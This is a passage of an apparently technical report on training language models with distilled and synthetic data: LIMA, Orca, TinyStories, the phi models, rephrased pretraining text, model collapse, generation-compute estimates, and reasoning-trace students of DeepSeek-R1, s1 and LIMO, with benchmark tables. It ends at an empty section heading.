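If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, a very small dataset might be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens. People wrote nearly all of the examples. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

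Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". By alignment they mean the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they propose that it teaches the model which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

On 300 prompts, crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and preferred LIMA overall to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the ratings ChatGPT gave its answers.

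LIMA, which involved almost no distillation, suggests that a developer with a strong base model can get much of a chatbot's manner without a teacher model. But the evidence again rests on preference ratings, which the False Promise study had found unreliable. LIMA's training answers averaged nearly 700 tokens and Alpaca's about 65, so a preference for longer answers could account for some of LIMA's lead.

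Later papers question how much the hypothesis explains. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with a few examples doesn't measure how much of what alignment teaches is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the original statement of the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". It adds that supporters rely on different kinds of evidence, since some adapt a model with few examples, some by changing few parameters, and some with only a well-written prompt.

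### Orca's reply

In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft agreed that earlier imitation models had copied style, but blamed the data. They argued that the examples had been too few and too similar, with answers too brief to show how the teacher reached them. They took 5 million questions from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks, and added instructions telling the teacher, for example, to think step by step and justify its answer. ChatGPT answered all 5 million questions, and GPT-4 answered 1 million of the same questions. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, then on GPT-4's.

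The main test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that include logical deduction and tracking objects as they change hands. The team also used AGIEval, which draws on university entrance, law and other exams.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca 13B | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 92% of the points it gave ChatGPT's, but Vicuna got only 48% of ChatGPT's score on BIG-Bench Hard. Orca matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard but trailed it by 5.5 points on the examinations. On both tests, Orca was about 18 to 20 points behind GPT-4.

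These figures compare Orca with Vicuna and not with undistilled LLaMA, so they don't show how much Orca gained from its teachers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured 39.3 on BIG-Bench Hard for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with three worked examples in the prompt. Orca and Vicuna were tested without examples, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Vicuna's 23.3 probably understates what its base model could do. Orca's training data also differed from Vicuna's in the number and type of questions, not only in the explanations.

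Some independent evidence suggests that the explanations help. In experiments by Wang, Ivison and colleagues, training the same LLaMA on 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 14.5 to 40. Step-by-step solutions can evidently help a great deal even when a stronger model doesn't write them.

Orca's data took far more generation compute than Alpaca's. FLAN-v2 questions average about 356 tokens in Wang, Ivison and colleagues' sample. If the answers averaged 200, an assumed figure, the teachers wrote 1.2 billion tokens and processed about 3.3 billion in all. Using GPT-3's 300 billion pretraining tokens again for both teachers gives:

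leverage ratio ≈ 3D / T = 3 × (300 × 10⁹) / (3.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 270

The true ratio is probably higher, since OpenAI is likely to have pretrained the newer models on more text.

Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues changed the training examples for *Orca 2* (2023) because a small model may need to work in steps through a question that GPT-4 can answer directly. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on which approach to take, then removed those instructions from the examples, so that the student had to learn to choose an approach from the question alone. They created about 817,000 new examples and trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them together with the original Orca data. On reasoning tests, the students matched or beat models five to ten times larger, but they kept many of LLaMA-2's limitations, including gaps in its knowledge.

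## Synthetic text for pretraining: TinyStories, the Phi models and their successors

Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca all started from base models that Meta had pretrained. A developer can also use generated text earlier, when the student's parameters are still random. Such a student has no existing abilities to elicit, so anything it can do comes from the text it trains on. But it needs a great deal of text to learn grammar, facts and reasoning.

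### TinyStories

Eldan and Li (2023) asked in *TinyStories* how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Models with about 125 million parameters usually became incoherent after a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that web text covers too many subjects for a small model to absorb.

For TinyStories, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. A model given the same prompt repeatedly writes very similar stories, even at a high temperature. To vary the stories, Eldan and Li compiled about 1,500 basic words, and each prompt required the story to use a random noun, verb and adjective from the list, such as "thunder", "decorate" and "ancient". If the list has equal numbers of each, it allows about 125 million combinations. Prompts could also require features such as dialogue or a bad ending.

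Most of the students had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each trained on a single chip in at most 30 hours. GPT-4 scored their continuations of about 50 story openings on a scale with a maximum of ten.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, about 1 million parameters | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| TinyStories, about 8 million | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
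| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Simple reasoning appeared only in the larger students. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog. Her mother refuses, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". A student with 33 million parameters continued with "her dad for a cat", while one with 2.5 million had Lily ask her mother for a dog again. The 1-million-parameter student failed every test of everyday facts.

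GPT-2 was at a disadvantage because it was trained on general web text and tested only on children's stories, which are all the TinyStories models can write. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write coherently at a far smaller size than expected if its training text is narrow enough.

### phi-1 and the textbook recipe

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Python programming. They argued that most public code makes poor teaching material because it depends on other files, has few comments or only adjusts settings. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, then trained a small classifier on the ratings to select about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens.

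GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises. The textbook prompts specified different topics and audiences to keep the text varied, and the exercise prompts constrained the function's name. The student, a 1.3-billion-parameter model called phi-1, trained on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, and then on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval's programming tasks, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5.

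A version with 350 million parameters helps separate the effects of the three datasets. When it was trained on unfiltered code, its score levelled off at 12.2%, even after about 200 billion tokens. Filtering the code raised the score to 17.7%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and adding the exercises raised it to 45%. The larger model likewise went from 29% to 50.6% after the exercises, so the smallest dataset produced by far the largest gain. Each exercise is a description of a function that the model has to write. HumanEval uses the same format, so the score may overstate phi-1's general programming ability.

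### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the recipe to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics, put samples of web text into the prompts for variety, and generated about 20 billion tokens. They then trained three models of the same design as phi-1: one on only filtered web text and code, one on the generated text plus phi-1's data, and one on a mixture.

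| Test (% correct) | Filtered web and code only | phi-1.5 (mostly generated) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

The generated text helped most with mathematics, which the models solved by writing code, and made no difference on HellaSwag. The model trained on the mixture did better still on mathematics and code, but it trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5 (300 billion against 150 billion, counting repeats), so some of its lead may come from longer training.

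Microsoft generated far more synthetic text for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of generated dataset totalling about 400 billion tokens. For most of them, a model turned a passage from a web page, book or code repository into an exercise, a discussion or a reasoning problem. In some cases the model then criticised and rewrote its draft. For other datasets, it read existing code and wrote the request that would have produced it. The team kept such a pair only if code regenerated from the request closely matched the original.

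They also collected questions people had posted online and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if none did. Questions written by people worked substantially better than generated ones. The team also found that small errors in a source passage could make the text generated from it much worse.

Generated text made up 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain phi-4, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. The rest was ordinary web text, code, books and academic papers. The team reached the 40% by repeating 290 billion tokens of generated text about 14 times. In smaller trials, repeating generated text had raised MMLU scores more than adding fresh web pages.

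The main teacher was GPT-4o. The table also includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same size.

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

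phi-4 beat GPT-4o on science and competition mathematics. The mathematics result is less remarkable than it looks, since Qwen2.5-14B also edged past GPT-4o. On GPQA, phi-4 scored 47.3 after supervised fine-tuning, still below GPT-4o. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then raised it to 53.6 in one round and 56.1 after a second, so the pretraining text can't take all the credit.

Phi-4's factual recall was very weak. Abdin and colleagues point out that training it to decline questions it couldn't answer lowered its SimpleQA score, which had been higher than Qwen2.5-14B's. But another of their experiments suggests the generated text was partly responsible. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on generated text alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and generated text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval but 14.8 points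 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Replacing half of its data with rewritten web pages cut the deficit to 7.7 points, presumably because rewritten pages preserve names, dates and other details that a teacher model would seldom include in an exercise.

### Writing new text and rephrasing old text

A teacher model that writes a textbook from a list of topics draws the facts from its own parameters, while one that rephrases a web page takes most of them from the page. Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, mostly takes the first approach. Its second version has about 27 billion tokens. The high-quality portion of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC alone includes 1.5 trillion tokens of rephrased text.

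Those figures come from *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation. According to the report, rephrasing had become the dominant approach by 2025, and the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported substantial use of it or meaningful gains from it.

DatologyAI tested whether a large teacher's knowledge explains the benefit of synthetic text. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 tests. Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of real web text gave 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with 10 billion tokens from Cosmopedia, which a much larger model had written, gave 47.1%. Replacing it with plain summaries of the same web pages, written by a model with 8 billion parameters, gave 46.7%. Most of Cosmopedia's small benefit could therefore come from packing more information into each token.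 DatologyAI's own rephrased data reached 50.4%.

DatologyAI reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of its data matched the result of training on 180 billion tokens of open web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nemotron-CC's high-quality synthetic text was 2.7-fold. The second comparison is more informative because the open web text was only lightly filtered, while DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages. The company has a commercial interest in the result.

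### How much to mix in, and which model should write it

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed unfiltered web text with three kinds of generated text: pages rewritten in a clear encyclopedic style, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. They measured how well each model predicted unfamiliar text.

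Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. When the data budget was large, a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same prediction accuracy as one trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

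phi-4 used nearly twice as much generated text, but its developers chose their mixture by benchmark scores, many of them for reasoning. A model can get better at solving mathematics problems without getting better at predicting an average web page, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

These speed-ups don't count the compute spent generating the text. Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters and tested data budgets on students with 1 billion parameters, so generating a token took about 14 billion FLOP and training on it took about 6 billion. If a third of the training text is generated and the student sees it once, generation adds 78% to the training compute. This reduces a fivefold speed-up to 2.8 and a tenfold one to 5.6, before counting the compute the generator uses to process the source pages. The saving would be larger if several students were trained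 on the same text.

A stronger generator doesn't seem to help much with rephrasing. Kang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produced better text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. DatologyAI found only marginal gains from generators with more than 3 billion parameters.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, put the threshold for generator size at about 1 billion parameters. They trained students on equal parts real and rephrased text and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The best curated web collection scored 13.8, and only one of eight earlier rephrasing prompts clearly beat it. When the rephrasing turned pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, students scored 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter generator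 and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Small differences may be noise, since for one size of student the score fell by 1.2 points when the generator grew from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, then rose by 1.7 when it grew to 12 billion.

If a small open model can do the rephrasing, a developer gains little by using a rival's best model for it. These experiments don't rule out a benefit from a strong teacher when the synthetic text adds difficult reasoning missing from the source page. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate this kind of text.

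Recent work also adapts the generated text to the student. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that pauses when the student stops improving, updates the generator to write text that is more informative for the student, and then rephrases the same pages again. Because updating the generator is training, a developer using this method would be doing training as well as inference.

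### Model collapse

Kang and colleagues credit Ilia Shumailov and colleagues with formalising the idea of model collapse in 2023. Collapse can happen when each model trains on text from the one before. That text is only a sample of what the earlier model could write, so it may lack rare words and unusual ideas, which the next model then can't learn. Over several generations the text becomes less varied and errors build up. Kang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% generated text could cause collapse in a small model.

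Developers normally add generated text to their real data instead of replacing it, which limits how much error builds up over successive generations of models. Suppose, as a simple case, that each model learns only the average of its training data and then generates a new batch of examples around that average. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a random error of the same typical size, so after k generations the variance of the total error is k times that of the first. If the developer keeps all the batches, the kth makes up only 1/k of the data and adds 1/k² as much variance as the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65 times the variance of the first error, however many generations follow.

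A language model is far more complicated than an average, and the calculation shows that errors stay limited but not that generated text helps. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on generated text. They saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures containing generated textbooks often followed the pattern predicted for collapse, particularly when there was little data. Rephrasing may be safer because every generated page starts from a real one.

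### What the text costs to generate

GPT-3.5 wrote at most 1.18 billion tokens for phi-1. Gunasekar and colleagues list it at 175 billion parameters, which gives:

2 × (175 × 10⁹) × (1.18 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Pretraining phi-1 on about 51 billion tokens took 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost the same amount. If GPT-3.5 trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, the leverage ratio was at least 760.

Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate a much larger corpus, FinePhrase, which contains 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages. The table compares both corpora with DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data and with a hypothetical case in which a teacher the size of R1 writes phi-4's 400 billion tokens. It counts only the generated tokens that were kept, not prompts or discarded text.

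| Generated text | Generator's active parameters | Tokens written | Generation compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 textbooks and exercises | 175 billion | 1.18 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| R1's fine-tuning examples | 37 billion | 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion | 486 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| phi-4's generated text, if R1 had written it | 37 billion | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10²² |

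FinePhrase has about 400 times as much text as phi-1's generated data but took only four times the compute to write, because its generator is much smaller. Reading the source pages takes considerable further compute. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the original documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rephrased versions 708, so the generator processed about 2.8 tokens, counting input and output, for every one it wrote. At that ratio, FinePhrase would have taken 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total.

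In the hypothetical phi-4 case, the leverage ratio is about 110, compared with 10,300 for R1's fine-tuning examples. The ratio is lower because pretraining needs far more generated text. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that already has language and general knowledge, and Microsoft used only about 8 billion tokens for phi-4's supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, generated text has to be a sizeable share of the student's training data. At Kang and colleagues' 30%, a 10-trillion-token run needs 3 trillion tokens of rephrased text, or 300 billion repeated ten times.

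Pretraining a student also takes much more compute than fine-tuning one. Pretraining phi-4 took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300 times what DeepSeek needed to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student. A limit on training compute could therefore apply to a model built this way even if the compute used to generate the text didn't count toward the limit.

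## Training on reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1's students and thousand-example datasets

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, takes far fewer tokens than pretraining on generated text, which can take hundreds of billions. From late 2024 to early 2025, several groups used traces to make openly available models strong at competition mathematics. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, while two academic groups reported large gains from about a thousand.

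All of these groups tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a lead of a few points on a single run is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### What a trace adds to an answer

*DeepSeek-R1* prints a training example in which n positive numbers, a₁ to aₙ, add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the n that makes Sₙ a whole number, and the answer is 12. A student trained on the answer alone learns to predict a single number, which will hardly help it with the next problem.

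In the trace, the model treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle and derives Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). The trace then includes a remark that this looks too simple, followed by a check of the earlier steps. Next, the model sets Sₙ equal to a whole number m, which gives (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factor pairs of 289 are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17, and the second would make n zero, so n² must be 144.

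The student trains on every token of the reasoning trace. Each step is much easier to predict from the steps before it than the final answer is from the question. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result later. DeepSeek adds that solutions written by people often leave out checking and reconsidering, so they make poorer training material than a model's own traces.

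*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much a student model loses when its training data omits the reasoning steps. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general subjects. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 31.4% when trained on the final answers alone. Its programming score didn't fall, presumably because a program itself contains the method.

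Cutting the answers short lowered scores much less. When Jiang cut them off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, the student kept at least 93% of its score on every test. The wording also had little effect. When another model freely rephrased the teacher's answers, the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500.

The truncation result may not carry over to long traces, because Jiang had switched off the teacher's extended reasoning and many of its answers were probably complete before the cut. The same cut would remove most of the working and the conclusion from a 10,000-token R1 trace. The drop to 31.4% may also overstate the benefit of training on worked solutions. The student was already a capable chat model, and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop writing out its working, which would explain part of the drop.

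### Distilling o1 without seeing its reasoning

OpenAI's o1 models, released from September 2024, write long traces but show users only a summary. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled them despite this limit. The group collected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had a cheaper OpenAI model rewrite the existing solutions at greater length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on these longer solutions, to train it to write long answers, and then on tens of thousands of traces distilled from o1. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, the group obtained the traces by prompting o1-mini to expand its summaries.

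The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. Huang and colleagues said the student surpassed o1-preview, but it led by only one problem. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that o1-mini also beats o1-preview, so the student had not overtaken its teacher. The comparison also omits the base model, which specializes in mathematics, so the student's gain is unknown.

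In a second experiment, training on such traces changed how a model answered but did not improve its factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B chat model on 10,750 English and Chinese examples built from their distilled o1 answers. Its score on a set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2, but its SimpleQA score went from 10.6% to 10.4%, and its score on a Chinese test of general factual accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.7.

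### The scores of R1's students

DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible. Of the 804,745 fine-tuning examples, 395,285 are in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects. For some reasoning problems that a simple rule couldn't grade, DeepSeek used its V3 model to compare each attempt with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped traces with long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were hard to read.

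DeepSeek sampled these traces from an intermediate version of the model, saved after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning, rather than from the final R1. It then fine-tuned V3's base model on the full set as a step towards R1, and used the same set to train its six smaller students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems.

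| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
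| V3 base fine-tuned on the same set | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Checkpoint that wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, AIME and MATH-500, but was far behind it on science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Size mattered least on MATH-500, where the 32-billion-parameter student led the smallest by 10 points, and most on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where it led by 44 and 40 points respectively. The 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of the checkpoint that generated its traces on AIME, but was 8.6 points behind on GPQA, which depends more on factual knowledge.

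DeepSeek didn't report scores for the student's base model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA. If those scores are the starting point, distillation closed 86% of the gap to the final R1 on AIME and 58% on GPQA. Both shares are approximate because DeepSeek started from the base model rather than the chat version, and different teams ran the tests.

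### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

R1 gained its ability largely through reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do the same without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
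| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Extra compute at this stage probably doesn't explain distillation's lead. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 512 answers per step, or more than 5 million in all. If they averaged 5,355 tokens, like the distillation examples, generating them and training on them once took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distillation took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP if DeepSeek discarded nothing, and about 8 × 10²¹ if it made 19 attempts per kept answer, the upper limit. The distilled student also benefited from searching that a much larger model had already done, and neither figure includes the compute for that search.

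The gap between distillation and reinforcement learning may be wider for even smaller models. DeepSeek reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The 7-billion-parameter distilled student scored 55.5%. A separate reinforcement learning run on the older Qwen2-Math-7B did better, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's ordinary chat version.

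DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to make a small model reason well, but that advancing further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The experiment supports the first claim more directly than the second, because DeepSeek didn't try to produce a model better than R1 through distillation.

### s1's thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half from a collection of online mathematics problems, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed questions that overlapped with their tests.

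They then cut the collection to 1,000 questions in three steps. First, they removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. Next, they had Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters attempt each question and dropped any that either model solved, which left 24,496. Finally, they sorted these by subject, repeatedly picked a subject at random, and drew one question from it, favouring those with long traces. They took 384 of the 1,000 directly from sources they considered high-quality.

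Fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-32B chat model on the result took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, closing 70% of the gap to Gemini's 60.0%. A technique called budget forcing then raised it to 56.7%. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program adds the word "Wait" instead, which often leads the model to recheck its work. This second gain comes from extra computing when the student runs, not from more training data.

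Extra computing alone didn't produce the rest of the gain. The undistilled model still scored below s1 when Muennighoff and colleagues had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer.

To test their selection, they trained the same model on other subsets and on the full collection.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
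| 1,000 examples at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that the other 58,000 examples add little. The evidence for this is weak on AIME, where the 95% confidence interval for the full set relative to the selected thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Training on the full set took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the selected thousand, so the selection saved student training compute.

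Selecting 1,000 traces saved no generation compute, because Gemini had already written all 59,000. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per trace, Gemini wrote about 295 million tokens, roughly a fifteenth as many as DeepSeek's set contains. Assuming also that the teacher was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the leverage ratio would be about 150,000. Counting only the 1,000 kept traces would misleadingly raise the ratio to 9 million.

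### LIMO's 817 examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered problems much more strictly in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions and used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to remove those it could solve in a few attempts. Stronger models, including R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student, then attempted the rest, and the researchers kept only the problems these models usually failed. After balancing the subjects, they had 817 problems.

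For each problem, the researchers collected official solutions, solutions by human experts and traces from R1 and other models. They removed those with wrong answers, studied the rest and found that the best ones gave more space to difficult steps, explained each idea before using it and often checked intermediate results. They then used rules and a language model to choose solutions with those qualities.

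Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-32B chat model. Before training, they measured its AIME score at 16.5%, 10 points lower than Muennighoff and colleagues had. After training, it scored 57.1%. Its score on a Chinese high school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the training set contained no Chinese problems.

In separate tests on 500 problems each, the choice of solutions and the choice of problems both affected students' scores. Students trained on the best-organised solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the barest solutions to the same problems. When R1 wrote all the solutions, replacing easy problems with past AIME problems added about 16 points. Some of the 16-point gain may come from practising on the same kind of contest, though the harder set also gave the best result on MATH-500.

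The dataset is small, but the work of choosing it may not have been. Suppose the pool held 10 million problems and the 7-billion-parameter model made four attempts at each, with 1,000 tokens per attempt. This would take:

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek could have generated each of its 804,745 examples once with 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. LIMO's filtering needs only a small open model, not the teacher, but counting only the compute for its 817 traces leaves out most of the total.

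### Whether more examples still help

Published results for 32-billion-parameter students span nearly three orders of magnitude in dataset size. The s1 row excludes budget forcing. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are open models that Muennighoff and colleagues included in their comparison, and QwQ-32B-Preview is an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Student or dataset | Examples | Main teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
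|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and others | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | R1 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek's student | 804,745 | R1 checkpoint | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Going from 17,000 R1 traces to DeepSeek's set of about 800,000 added 9 points on AIME, 4 on GPQA and 1 on MATH-500. More data therefore still seems to help on the hardest problems, but the number of traces needed per point rises steeply. MATH-500 is a poor test of this because a thousand examples already bring a student close to its ceiling.

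The OpenThoughts row doesn't fit the pattern of the others. This collection of R1 solutions comes from the project described in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), but the scores come from a student that Ye and colleagues trained as a comparison for LIMO. They attributed its low scores to unfocused problem selection. However, it did worse than a student trained on a seventh as many R1 traces, and it scored 39.0% on primary school mathematics, where the base model scored 56.7%. A fault in the training or in extracting the final answers is at least as likely an explanation, so the comparison is poor evidence that training on 817 examples works better than training on 114,000.

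The teacher matters as well as the number of traces. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B each trained on about 17,000 traces, but Bespoke-32B, which learned from R1, scored 20 points higher on AIME than Sky-T1, which learned from QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 itself scored about 30 points higher than QwQ-32B-Preview. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's in a later version of their model, s1.1, which they consider the better model.

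*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the outcome of full-scale distillation as dependent on teacher quality, the number of traces and the data mixture. Few of the comparisons above vary only one of these.

### Elicitation or transfer

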